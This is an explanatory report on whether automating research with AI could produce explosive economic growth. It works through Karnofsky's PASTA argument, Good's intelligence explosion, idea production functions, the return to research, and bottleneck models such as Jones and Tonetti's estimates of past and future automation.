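# Automated research, the pace of technological change, and when new technologies would arrive

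## The argument that more researchers, human or artificial, mean faster progress

Technological progress is growth in what people can make and do with the resources they have. Most of it comes from research in a broad sense, in which scientists, engineers and inventors try things and other people adopt what works. The pace of progress therefore depends partly on how much research a society does, which until now has depended on how many people it could train and spare for the work. Automated research is scientific and engineering work that once needed human researchers but is done by machines. If machines could do all research, the supply of researchers would depend on how many machines people could build and run, and technology might advance much faster than it ever has.

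The idea goes back at least to the early 1960s. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explained it for general readers in *The Most Important Century*, a series of posts on his blog Cold Takes. He claims almost no originality for it, since he was mostly summarising technical reports by colleagues. Some steps in his argument are much better supported than others.

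### Why the number of minds matters

In standard growth models, an economy's output depends on its labour, its capital (machines, energy sources and almost everything else that is not labour) and its productivity. Productivity is usually measured as total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. If ten carpenters with ten saws make 100 chairs a week, and a better order for the cuts lets them make 110 with the same saws, TFP has risen by 10 percent. Adding an eleventh carpenter and an eleventh saw would also have raised output, but not TFP.

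People supply labour and also have the ideas that raise productivity. Economists describe the second role with an idea production function, an equation that relates the rate of new discoveries to research effort (researchers plus the equipment and computing power for their experiments) and the existing stock of technology. Suppose ten engineers find ten improvements a year to a new kind of engine, and ten years later the same ten find only five a year because the easy ones have gone. An idea production function for engines has to fit both facts and also give the number of improvements that twenty engineers would find.

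Karnofsky's first step joins these pieces into a loop in which more ideas bring more output, more output feeds more people, and more people have more ideas. Growth models that include the whole loop produce accelerating growth under plausible assumptions. According to Cold Takes, the loop broke a couple of hundred years ago with the demographic transition, when richer people began to have fewer children instead of more. Extra output then made people richer without adding more people to have ideas, and growth has since held roughly steady. Economists dispute how well the older record fits this account.

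### From copied people to automated research

His second step is a thought experiment about the Duplicator, a machine borrowed from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*. It instantly copies an adult, including their skills and memories. Each copy costs something to make, but the number of copies is unlimited. Copies of the biologist Jennifer Doudna, who co-invented the gene-editing method CRISPR, could run all the experiments she has no time for, and other copies of her could go into physics or computer science. More output would again pay for more minds, but without the twenty-year wait for a child to grow up.

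Karnofsky illustrates the argument with a small numerical example. A hundred people make 100 units of goods in a year. Every ten units are enough to create one more copy of a person, and every hundred people have five ideas a year, each of which raises productivity by about one percent. In the second year there are 110 people, each making 1.05 units, so output is 115.5. Under the same rules, output passes 600 in the tenth year, and annual growth has risen from 15 percent at the start to a third. Later the figures become too large for a spreadsheet.

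The explosive growth in that example is easy to confuse with two milder kinds of change. An economy that grows by 2 percent a year doubles about every 35 years.

- A one-off gain lifts its output by, say, 10 percent, after which it goes on growing at 2 percent.
- A higher steady growth rate, say 4 percent, cuts the doubling time to about 18 years and leaves it there.
- In explosive growth the rate itself keeps rising. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the first takes 35 years, the next 17.5, the next 8.75, and the whole endless series fits inside 70 years.

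No real economy can become infinite, and Karnofsky takes the infinity to mean the fastest possible growth until the economy reaches physical limits. He calculates that an economy could double every year for at most about 250 years before the number of atoms in the galaxy limited its growth.

The third step replaces the Duplicator, which no one can build, with software. Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* describes a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA, meaning AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. It could be one system or many, with some writing papers, some checking them for errors and some allocating the work. He means it to be narrower than artificial general intelligence, usually defined as a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can, since a research system need not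 be good at anything else. Computers already contributed to innovation when he wrote. He thought they had not started the loop because they could not do everything needed to have new ideas and to get themselves copied more cheaply, so the number of humans still determined the pace of innovation.

PASTA would restore the feedback loop in two ways. Better technology speeds up research, which brings better technology (the technological feedback loop). Higher output also pays for more machines and more research, which raises output again (the economic feedback loop). In *The "most important century" blog post series*, a short summary on Cold Takes, Karnofsky concludes that the distant future could arrive very soon after PASTA does.

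Karnofsky's main example of what might arrive is digital people: computer-simulated minds with human-like abilities, which could be copied like any other software and run at different speeds. He thinks nobody can forecast when neuroscientists will understand the brain well enough to simulate one, and that they do not seem close. He still thinks digital people could arrive within a few decades, but only because something else, mainly advanced AI, might first speed up all of science.

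In the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, Karnofsky suggested that 100,000 years of progress could happen in ten years, or in one, which would be a speed-up of ten thousand or a hundred thousand times. The earlier steps of the argument give a reason to expect acceleration, but they don't yield a number of that size. It is best to treat the figures as an illustration of what explosive growth could mean if it ran for long enough.

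### Which research, and how much of it

AI research is one field among many, and a convenient one to automate. Much of it consists of writing and testing software, which a machine can do entirely on a computer, and advances in it produce better machines for further research. Research in other fields can also involve growing cells, building prototypes and waiting for patients to recover. Automating AI research could produce very capable software while drug trials took as long as before. It would speed up medicine or neuroscience only if the resulting systems could also do the work those fields require.

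Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in “most important century”*, suggests that his argument might need advances in only a fairly small set of technologies: better computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes that build more computers where energy and metal are plentiful. These could start a feedback loop in energy, materials and computing power. Digital people would also require either neuroscience that AI could do largely in simulation or by learning much faster from real experiments, or some other insight into how to make such minds.

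The same post is mainly about partial automation, which Karnofsky calls the weakest point of his series. Full automation would leave no tasks for humans. But if AI could do only 99 percent of what research needs, perhaps proposing experiments but not running them, or running them but not getting regulatory clearance, the last one percent might hold everything up. He grants that growth could be dramatically lower as a result. If machines instantly do the work that used to fill 90 of a project's 100 days, the project still takes ten days, and more capable machines would not shorten it further. The gain is large but happens only once, so it does not lead to explosive growth. Even fully automated research might have to wait for slow experiments. Karnofsky accepts most of this and admits that he has not shown how each activity could be made quick. He expects that closer study would support him,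 but this is a hunch.

The part of research that remains slow matters less the more easily other inputs can replace it. Economists measure this ease of replacement by the elasticity of substitution. It is very high for two brands of petrol and close to zero for lorries and drivers, since a hundred drivers with ten lorries can still take out only ten lorries at a time. When the elasticity is below one, the scarcer input limits the result however much there is of the other. Suppose research combines thinking and laboratory work in equal weights, with an elasticity of one half. With the same laboratories, ten times as much thinking then yields about 1.8 times as much research, and a million times as much thinking yields just under twice as much.

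*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay that predicts a very large acceleration, makes the same concession in words: research involves physical experiments and tinkering, so each addition of AI thinking helps less unless physical labour grows too. Nobody can settle from first principles how low the elasticity is for research, and much of the disagreement about automated research is about that number.

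### Good's intelligence explosion

Long before Karnofsky, the British mathematician Irving John Good made a bolder claim. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton. People would educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. He thought an "explosive development in science" would follow, far faster than any before it, and guessed that this would happen in 1978. One of the book's associate editors cautioned that some problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make headway on them.

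Good gave the better-known version of his argument in 1965. According to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

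The word is too strong. The premise implies that the machine can design a better machine, but Good doesn't say how much better or how long it would take. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) gives a simple counterexample in which each generation improves by half as much as the one before. The machine can keep improving itself forever without ever exceeding twice its starting intelligence.

*The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), written as a reply, points out that shrinking gains can still add up without limit, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. This is correct, but it supports Good's claim less than it seems to, because the sum grows so slowly that it needs more than 12,000 terms to reach ten. If each improvement takes as long as the last, progress of this kind continues forever without becoming an explosion.

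*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) applies the same doubt to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's later version of the argument. Bostrom calls a system's resistance to further improvement its "recalcitrance". If recalcitrance stays constant, a system that uses its intelligence to improve itself grows exponentially. The paper counts this as an explosion, though in this report's terms it is a steady growth rate. But recalcitrance might rise with intelligence, for instance because the easy discoveries come first, and if it rises enough there is no explosion. The paper calls this a reason to study recalcitrance, not a decisive objection, which seems right.

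Whether more researchers keep speeding up progress depends on the return to research, *r*, which is the percentage gain in technology that a one percent rise in research effort eventually brings. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) works out how this return affects growth when AI software improves itself and outside inputs stay fixed. If the return in the model is above one, each gain in the software supplies enough extra research to make the next proportional gain come sooner, and growth keeps accelerating. At exactly one, growth settles at a constant rate. Below one, discoveries get harder faster than the researchers get better. Good's conclusion therefore requires a return above one, and only measurement can show whether real research meets that condition.

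*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, considers it unlikely that the difficulty of research will decisively block explosive growth. One reason is that computation may become cheap enough for machine workers to multiply and raise output through their numbers alone, even if research yields little. This reason supports the case for explosive economic growth much more than the claim that new technologies will arrive early.

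### How large a speed-up the word "automation" promises

Critics have also objected that the definition of PASTA, which refers to automating the human activities needed to "speed up" science, does not specify by how much. Either a marginal speed-up or a thousandfold one would fit. Automation might also arrive gradually. Computers already do calculations, simulations and illustrations that once filled researchers' days. A scientist from an earlier century might say that machines had already taken over most of science, yet no explosion followed. Going from 90 to 99 percent automation could take years, with growth continuing at a familiar rate. It is therefore possible to believe that machines will one day do all of science and still doubt that the result will be explosive.

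Karnofsky answered that some degree of automation would bring faster scientific progress than anyone has ever seen, though he did not consider this self-evident or tightly proven. He based this on the feedback loop, projections from the long-run growth record and the potential of particular technologies. These are reasons to expect a large effect, but they do not make the definition of PASTA more precise. A forecast of "the year of PASTA" remains hard to score because two people could watch the same events and disagree about whether PASTA had arrived.

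A usable definition also needs a speed-up factor, the number of years of progress at a stated earlier pace that happen in one calendar year. It has to specify what counts as progress, since TFP, the abilities of AI systems and the arrival of a particular drug can move at very different speeds, as well as which fields the machines cover and what people still do in them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* comes closer with its phrase "a century in a decade", which is a speed-up factor of ten sustained for ten years. The paper adds that, because ideas get harder to find, average research effort over that decade would have to rise to far more than ten times its present level.

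## Growth models in which machines do research

The extra research effort needed to fit a century of progress into a decade depends on the form of the idea production function. Small changes to that function determine whether machine researchers would bring a slightly higher growth rate, a long burst of progress or explosive growth.

### The return to research and steady growth

In the model that Paul Romer published in 1990, an economy's growth rate is proportional to the amount of research it does. Aghion and Howitt (2008), in *Product Variety*, describe the output of research in that model as new kinds of product, which need not be better than the old ones. Write *A* for the level of technology, *g* for its growth rate, *R* for research effort and *c* for a fixed number. Romer's idea production function is then

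*g* = *c* × *R*

If ten thousand researchers raise technology by 2 percent a year, they can keep doing so forever, and twenty thousand would raise it by 4 percent a year.

In 1995 Charles Jones pointed out that the twentieth century had not gone like that. The economist Philip Trammell retells the objection in a post about a newer family of models, *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*. Populations had grown greatly, the share of people doing research had grown faster still, and the growth rate had not risen. Jones concluded that each advance makes the next one harder. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the theoretical literature, write his equation in roughly this form:

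*g* = *c* × *R*^λ / *A*^β

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. The exponent λ measures how well researchers can work in parallel. λ is one if doubling the effort doubles the discoveries, and less than one if some of the added researchers repeat others' work or have to wait for others' results. Romer's equation is the special case where λ is one and β is zero.

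For *g* to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow at the same rate. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of research effort, and the bottom grows at β times *g*. Setting the two equal gives

*g* = (λ/β) × growth rate of research effort

The ratio λ/β is the return to research, *r*. A common estimate for the whole economy, based on data on research effort and productivity, is about a third. With *r* = 0.32 and effort growing by 4 percent a year, technology grows by 0.32 × 4, or about 1.3 percent a year, which is plausible for TFP growth in a rich country.

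If the number of researchers stops growing, the numerator stays constant while the denominator rises, so growth slows toward zero. With λ equal to one, the 1.3 percent growth rate falls by half in 25 years and to about a quarter of a percent after a century. Researchers still make discoveries, but each year's discoveries are a smaller proportion of what people already know. A country can postpone this slowdown by moving more of its people into research, but only until there is no one left to move. In the long run, the number of human researchers can't grow faster than the population. Growth theorists call the model semi-endogenous because its long-run growth rate therefore depends on population growth, which is determined outside the model.

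### Machines in place of researchers

Suppose machines can now do everything human researchers do, while people still make all the goods. An economy can buy more machines whenever it has more output, so research effort grows with output and no longer with population alone. Output in this simple economy grows at *g* plus *n*, where *n* is population growth. Putting that into the steady-growth equation gives *g* = *r* × (*g* + *n*), and therefore

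*g* = *n* × *r* / (1 − *r*)

Trammell and Korinek work through a case with a return of one third. Technology grows at one third of the population growth rate before research is automated, and at one half of the population growth rate afterwards. If population grows by 1 percent a year, complete automation of research raises long-run technological growth from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year. The increase is surprisingly small because, although the extra output buys more machine researchers, ideas get harder to find faster than the new machines can make up for.

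As *r* approaches one, the denominator shrinks to zero. Above one, there is no steady growth rate, and growth accelerates even with a constant population.

The best-known version of this case is in Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In one of their examples, once machines have replaced all people in research, new ideas arrive at the rate *K* × *A*^φ, where *K* is capital. Output becomes infinite at a finite date if φ is above zero. The example sets λ to one, so φ equals 1 − β and is above zero exactly when *r* is above one. A return of 0.32 corresponds to a φ of about −2.1, far below the threshold of zero. Aghion and colleagues raise this objection themselves, since several studies suggest that innovation has been getting harder.

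They also consider gradual automation, in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human research tasks each year. A fixed number of researchers then work on fewer and fewer tasks, so the effort on each task grows as if the workforce were growing. This can keep technology growing steadily without population growth, but only while there are enough machines to cover the tasks they have taken over. In this model, with a constant population, having enough machines again requires φ to be above zero.

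### Large bursts without an explosion

A return below one rules out a lasting explosion in this model, but it allows a large temporary one. Trammell and Korinek expect rapid growth for a while as large amounts of capital move into research. They start from an estimate that the human brain performs around 10^15 computations a second. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about ten million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human researchers in the world. That capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years. At that rate, it would grow a hundredfold in five and a half years.

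Suppose *r* = 0.32, technology has been growing at 1.3 percent a year, and research effort jumps to a hundred times its earlier level and stays there. If λ is one, the equation implies that the next ten years bring as much progress as about 93 years at the previous pace. If λ is one half, because much of the new effort is duplicated, they bring about 55 years' worth. In both cases growth then fades because effort has stopped rising. Growth does not become explosive, but a particular technology would still arrive decades early. The calculation assumes that laboratories and test equipment have also grown a hundredfold.

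The return might also be higher for machines, and Trammell and Korinek give several reasons why. Human researchers have separate brains that exchange information slowly, whereas an AI developer can spend a larger budget on one bigger, well-connected system. The average ability of human researchers may also have fallen as the profession grew, because the most talented people joined first. An AI operator can avoid this problem by copying the best model as often as it likes. One estimate of the return without this selection effect is about 3/5. With that figure, automated research would raise steady growth from 0.6 to 1.5 times population growth, a much bigger change than from a third to a half, though still without an explosion.

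The strongest reason is that returns vary widely between fields. Chips have doubled in efficiency about every 18 months, while the workforce that designs them has grown only about a fifth as fast. This implies a return of about five, provided that the chip industry did not rely on discoveries made elsewhere. Trammell and Korinek also report evidence of a return above one for AI software. Growth could therefore explode in an economy that used only chips for its research, even though it could not in the economy as a whole, where the return is 0.32.

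Two arguments point the other way. First, progress may require information that only real economic activity produces, such as what workers learn on the job, and a large number of virtual researchers would eventually run short of it. Second, some of the reasons why ideas get harder to find would apply to machines too. Aghion and colleagues distinguish the burden of knowledge, which is the growing amount a researcher has to learn before reaching the frontier, from the exhaustion of easy discoveries. A machine that can absorb far more of the literature than a person might avoid the burden of knowledge, but it would search the same stock of undiscovered ideas. Nobody yet knows how much of the measured difficulty comes from each.

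### When a hyperbolic path reaches its end

An explosion can be far off even when the condition for it holds. Suppose the growth rate is proportional to *A*^*e*, where *A* is the level of technology. The acceleration exponent *e* is the percentage by which the growth rate rises when technology improves by one percent. In the model above, *e* equals λ − β, so if λ is one, an exponent of one half corresponds to a return of two.

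The finite date follows in one step. On such a path the number 1/*g* falls by exactly *e* every year, and growth becomes infinite when 1/*g* reaches zero. That takes

1 / (*e* × *g*) years

where *g* is the growth rate at the start. If *e* is 0.5 and technology is growing by 2 percent a year, 1/*g* starts at 50 and falls by a half each year, so the end is 100 years away. If technology is already growing by 50 percent a year, 1/*g* starts at 2 and the end is four years away. Aghion and colleagues derive the same formula in slightly different notation.

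The slower path looks like this:

| Years from the start | Growth rate | Technology (start = 1) | Technology at a steady 2 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 4% | 4 | 2.7 |
| 75 | 8% | 16 | 4.5 |
| 90 | 20% | 100 | 6.0 |
| 99 | 200% | 10,000 | 7.2 |

Half the wait passes before the growth rate doubles. Growth is good but unspectacular for the first fifty years, and most of the change comes in the last decade.

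Forecasts differ partly because they use different starting rates of improvement, which matter as much as the exponent. With the same exponent, a forecaster who starts from the growth rate of economy-wide productivity gets a date beyond most people's lifetimes. One who starts from the rate for AI software, which improves far faster, gets a date a few years away, but that date applies only to software.

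### Automating production as well

In the models so far, people still make all the goods, which ties output to the size of the workforce. If machines made the goods but did no research, growth would still rise sharply, because machines would build more machines. Suppose that each year's output equals half the value of the machines, that owners reinvest 40 percent of it, and that 5 percent of the machines wear out. The stock of machines then grows by 15 percent a year without any new ideas. If technology also improves at a steady rate, machines build new machines faster and faster, and the growth rate itself rises exponentially. Economists call this double-exponential growth. Output remains finite at every date, and Aghion and colleagues distinguish this from hyperbolic growth, in which output becomes infinite at a particular time.

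Double-exponential growth could produce an enormously rich economy whose technology advances no faster than before. For arrival dates, the more important case is the one in which machines work in both production and research, because each side then feeds the other. Let α be the share of production tasks that machines and other capital perform. If machines do all the research, growth becomes hyperbolic when

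*r* / (1 − α) > 1

With a return of 0.32, machines and other capital would have to do more than 68 percent of production, compared with about a third today. If they did all of it, any positive return would be enough. Trammell and Korinek therefore regard automated production as a more reliable route to fast growth than automated research, whereas most popular accounts of an intelligence explosion emphasize research. They add that automated research could hasten automated production, which might make an otherwise temporary acceleration permanent.

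Natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income. If that share stayed fixed, a return of just over 0.05 would be enough to satisfy the condition, but the share could change. In a version of the model where production requires resources and finding better ways to use them gets steadily harder, growth accelerates for a substantial period but eventually slows down, even with everything automated.

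Aghion and colleagues show that growth can be hyperbolic when machines do only half the tasks in both research and production, if the other returns are favourable. This example assumes that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly one. If the elasticity is below one, the tasks still done by humans limit growth, and hyperbolic growth requires complete automation.

### Feedback between software, hardware and the rest of the economy

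A single equation for "technology" leaves out the differences between fields that seem to matter most. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) split the economy into sectors whose discoveries raise the productivity of research in the others. Trammell and Korinek say that an earlier version of this model generalises the condition in the previous part.

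In the calibrated model, machines could take over four activities: research on AI software, research on computer hardware, general research that raises productivity in the rest of the economy, and the production of final output. These activities are linked by the technological feedback loop, in which better software and chips amount to more machine researchers, and the economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more computing power.

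Growth becomes explosive when the loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. With the paper's calibration, this happens approximately when

1 × software + 5 × hardware + 0.53 × general research + 1 × final output > 1

where each word stands for the share of that activity's tasks that machines have taken over.

If machines do all the software research, one percent more effective computing power (the number of chips multiplied by their quality and by the efficiency of their software) eventually makes software about one percent better, which raises effective computing power by another one percent. If machines do a fifth of hardware research, research effort there rises by only a fifth of a percent, but a return of five turns this into a one percent improvement in chip quality. Using the extra computing power in general research and final production also raises output,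 some of which buys more chips. The condition is met when these contributions add up to more than the original one percent, because each round of growth is then bigger than the last.

The 0.53 is consistent with the whole-economy return of 0.32 given earlier. Better technology also leads people to accumulate more capital, which raises the return to 0.32/0.6, or 0.53, if labour earns about 60 percent of income.

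The threshold for explosive growth is then about 13 percent if machines take over the same share of tasks in all four activities. It is 20 percent if they automate only hardware research, and about 100 percent if they automate only software research, so even complete automation of software research leaves growth at the boundary between steady and explosive. Automating only general research cannot produce explosive growth because its weight is only 0.53. This matches the modest effect that Trammell and Korinek find for automated research in a single-sector economy.

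Davidson and colleagues also simulate how long the explosion would take after a sudden rise in automation:

| Tasks that machines take over | Left side of the condition | Time to "singularity" |
|---|---|---|
| 15% in every activity | 1.13 | 16 years |
| 20% in every activity | 1.51 | 9 years |
| All software research, 5% of everything else | 1.33 | Within 6 years |

The last case, the paper's main result, is faster than the second even though its total is lower. This is probably because, as in the formula for the finite date, the wait depends on the starting growth rate as well as the strength of the feedback. Fully automating software research gives a large immediate boost to a technology that already improves quickly.

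Much of this result depends on the return assumed for hardware. In the last row, software research brings the total to the boundary, and the other activities add about 0.33, of which hardware supplies 0.25. If the true return in hardware were one instead of five, the total would fall from 1.33 to about 1.13. Growth in the model would still be explosive, but by a much smaller margin, and a slightly lower return in software would prevent the explosion.

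The six-year figure also depends on assumptions that make the process quick. The baseline has no bottlenecks, so the remaining human tasks never hold up the machines' work. Davidson and colleagues say that bottlenecks would not overturn the result if machines took over new tasks fast enough, but that is a demanding condition. Automation arrives as a sudden shock, and the six years are counted from that shock, so the figure is not a forecast of when machines will be able to do all software research. The simulated economy also invests an unrealistically high share of its output. The investment rate does not appear in the explosion condition, but a lower rate means fewer chips and a later date. Finally, "singularity" in the simulation means growth above 200 percent a year, at which the economy more than triples annually, rather than infinite growth.

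I would therefore separate the paper's two findings. 

The condition shows which sectors matter and roughly how much, and it does not depend on the rate of investment. The dates are much less reliable, because they change with every one of these assumptions.

### Another explanation for steady growth

All these results depend on Jones's explanation of why growth stayed steady while research effort rose, but many growth theorists prefer a different one. In what Trammell calls second-wave endogenous growth models, a constant number of researchers can improve a product at a constant percentage rate forever. A larger population does not speed this up, because it develops a wider range of products and spreads its researchers across them. If a country with ten thousand researchers and a hundred products doubles both, each product still has a hundred researchers and improves no faster than before.

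Economists have found that it takes ever more researchers to sustain exponential progress even within a single product line, as Jones would expect. Defenders of the rival account reply that returns could still be constant across the economy, because firms replace products that become too hard to improve with new ones that have more room for improvement. Trammell guesses that Jones's mechanism explains most, but not all, of the long decline in progress per researcher.

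He also found that in the rival models, where researchers spread over many products produce steady growth, concentrating the same researchers on a shrinking range of products would make growth accelerate. In almost all of these models, the gains would more than make up for the lost variety. If the models were literally true, a government could have had explosive growth at any time by restricting the number of products and paying for research on those that remained. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026), a working paper on the same problem, estimates that permanently cutting variety to early modern levels would bring about the same benefit as a hundredfold rise in income. It concludes that the growing variety of products is probably not the main reason why growth has failed to accelerate. This is a strong argument against the rival account, since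 it is hard to believe that every country and every large firm has overlooked a gain of that size.

There are two ways to keep the account, with opposite consequences for automated research. One is to suppose that extra researchers on the same product soon stop helping. Perhaps no team of any size or ability could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes, because some experiments have to follow one another. Technology would then have a maximum growth rate that more machine researchers could approach but never exceed. Trammell calculates that output could still grow double-exponentially if machines also did all the production. But new technologies would arrive only somewhat sooner. The maximum rate might rise if better technology shortened the experiments, or if machines could divide up a problem better than people can, but no one has good evidence about either.

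The other way is to accept that growth has been this inefficient. Machine researchers could then bring very fast growth just by coordinating on a narrow range of products, even if they were no smarter or more numerous than the human researchers of several generations ago. Trammell considers this much less plausible.

In a related group of models, firms' incentives limit growth. A company pays for research because it expects to profit from the result until a competitor improves on it. If machines make the next improvement arrive almost at once, that profit disappears, and so does the reason to invest. Aghion and colleagues give an example in which each innovation has two stages, and machines can do the first but people must do the second. Faster machines shorten the life of every innovation, so firms spend less on the human stage, and growth can fall below its level before automation. A government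 or charity that paid for research without expecting a profit would not face this limit.

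## Models in which slow tasks hold research back

Most of the explosion conditions above assume that plentiful machine work can make up for scarce human work. If it can't, the tasks machines have not yet learned set the pace of research, however good machines become at everything else.

### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Suppose a research project consists of equally costly tasks that a team has to do one after another. If machines do half of the tasks instantly, research goes twice as fast. If they do 90 percent, as in the earlier example of the hundred-day project, it goes ten times as fast. In general, when machines take over a share *s* of the work, the pace rises by a factor of

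1 / (1 − *s*)

Real machines also take time. If machines do 90 percent of the work ten times faster instead of instantly, the human tasks take 10 percent of the project's old time and the machines' tasks take 9 percent, so research is only 5.3 times faster.

When the tasks need not follow one another, the gain depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti are economists at Stanford. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive a formula for what happens when machines become infinitely good at tasks that make up a share *s* of costs and nothing else changes. For σ below one, output rises by a factor of

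(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ))

The formula was derived for economic output, but the algebra is the same for research. When σ is one half, the exponent is one and the formula reduces to the one for tasks done in sequence.

| Share of costs automated | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 2.2 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 99% | 4.6 times | 100 times | 1,000,000 times |

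Every entry is finite, even though the machines are assumed to be infinitely productive at the tasks they perform. Explosive growth requires research effort to keep multiplying, so if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, the automated share must keep approaching 100 percent. An elasticity of one or more puts no such limit on research effort.

The formula leaves the displaced researchers idle, which is too pessimistic. Suppose ten chemists do the first half of each project and ten others do the second half. If machines take over the first half, the project takes half as long. If the ten displaced chemists then help with the second half and double its speed, the project takes a quarter as long. Reassigning researchers in this way raises the exponent in the formula from σ/(1 − σ) to 1/(1 − σ). With σ at one half, automating 90 percent of the tasks then multiplies research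 by a hundred instead of ten. This only works if the displaced researchers can do the remaining tasks, and a theoretical physicist may not be much help in a drug trial.

### Seventy years of automation in the United States

Jones and Tonetti use a model of this kind to estimate how much of past American growth came from automation. In the model, a firm gives a task to a machine once the machine is as cheap as a worker. Because the costs are equal at that point, the gain comes only afterwards, as the machine improves faster than a worker would have.

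In the March 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. They imagine that American businesses automated no further tasks after 1950 but kept improving the machines they had. In that case, 87 percent of the TFP growth up to 2023 would not have happened, because the tasks still done by people would have limited the gains from better machines.

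These results depend on an elasticity of substitution between tasks well below one. The March draft uses 0.3, since most estimates of how easily capital replaces labour lie between about 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still. They also note that computing's share of business income has fallen from about 4.3 to 3.0 percent since 2000, even though computing has become vastly cheaper and more plentiful. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen.

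The measure of automation is much weaker evidence. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list 100 or more essential tasks in each industry, and then to estimate how far machines had taken over each task in various years. On this measure, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. The January draft calls the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in the results and warns that the numbers are likely to change, which they did. In the January estimate, stopping automation in 1950 would have eliminated 134 percent of TFP growth, more than all of it, because everything else in the estimate would have made productivity fall. Halving the measured rate of automation reduced this to 45 percent. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave in February, attributes around half of past growth to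 automation, though perhaps using a different definition.

The January draft also works through two extreme cases with an elasticity of one half. Software accounts for about 2 percent of American output, so infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2 percent. If machines became infinitely good at all the work a person can do at a computer, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of output, output would rise by 50 percent. Spread over a decade, that gain would add about four percentage points a year to growth. The gain would be larger if the displaced office workers moved into the remaining jobs. If this doubled the labour available for those jobs, output in the model would double.

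### A slow explosion

Jones and Tonetti project the future with a model in which new ideas improve machines, better machines lead firms to automate more tasks, and automation makes ideas easier to produce. In the January draft, income per person at first grows 1.4 percent a year, and growth then accelerates for at least 75 years. Yet output per person is only 4 percent above the old trend after 20 years and 19 percent above it after 40.

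This is slow even though the model meets the condition for explosive growth. The acceleration exponent, which here applies to income instead of technology, is 0.4, so the formula for the finite date gives 1 / (0.4 × 0.014), or about 178 years. Jones and Tonetti also vary what happens to the last human tasks. Machines eventually do everything in one version, never do 3 percent of the tasks in another, and get ever closer to doing everything in a third. The three paths are almost identical for 75 years. After that, growth in the version with permanent human tasks falls towards half a percent a year, the rate at which people improve at those tasks, while growth in the other two becomes explosive.

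The projection that output will be 4 percent above trend after 20 years assumes that AI continues the automation of the past seventy years. If AI also causes a one-time 25 percent rise in research productivity, the projection increases to 22 percent.

The March draft widens the range further. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as quickly as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060. Jones and Tonetti describe even this explosion as notably slow, because the last weak links delay it. Many people now alive would still see it, a possibility that the 4 percent figure does not reflect.

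Critics mostly dispute how soon automation will come. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 in the fastest scenario. The blogger expects at least 30 percent by then because he thinks machines will take over tasks earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the gap between economists and AI developers to the weight economists give to bottlenecks.

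The January projection is also difficult to apply to automated research because, in its model, ideas are made from the same output as everything else, so research becomes automated at exactly the same pace as the rest of the economy. The model can't represent a world in which machines do nearly all AI research while people still do the plumbing and nursing. The projection is therefore better evidence about slow, broad automation than about a sudden change in research.

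### Bottlenecks inside research

Benjamin Jones, who wrote the 2017 paper on AI and growth with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones, applied the same reasoning to research itself in 2025. According to the summary in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), he argues that if some steps of research are hard to improve, they limit how much AI can add to the production of ideas, however much it improves the other steps.

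A bottleneck in research affects technology less than it affects research effort, but it also reduces the gain from automating the other steps. Suppose machines become infinitely good at tasks that make up a third of research costs. With an elasticity of one half and no reassignment of researchers, research effort rises by 50 percent. With the whole-economy return to research of 0.32, this eventually improves technology by about 14 percent. This one-time gain equals about ten years of progress at the 1.3 percent annual TFP growth used earlier.

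Faster competition can discourage firms from paying for research, and it can also change the kind of research they choose. In Bazzichi and colleagues' model, the elasticity between research tasks is exactly one, and AI makes it easier to combine ideas from distant fields. Firms respond at first by attempting more radical inventions. But as machines do a larger share of the research, competitors replace each invention sooner, and firms may return to smaller, safer improvements. Progress can still speed up because these improvements come more often, but it can slow down if they become small enough.

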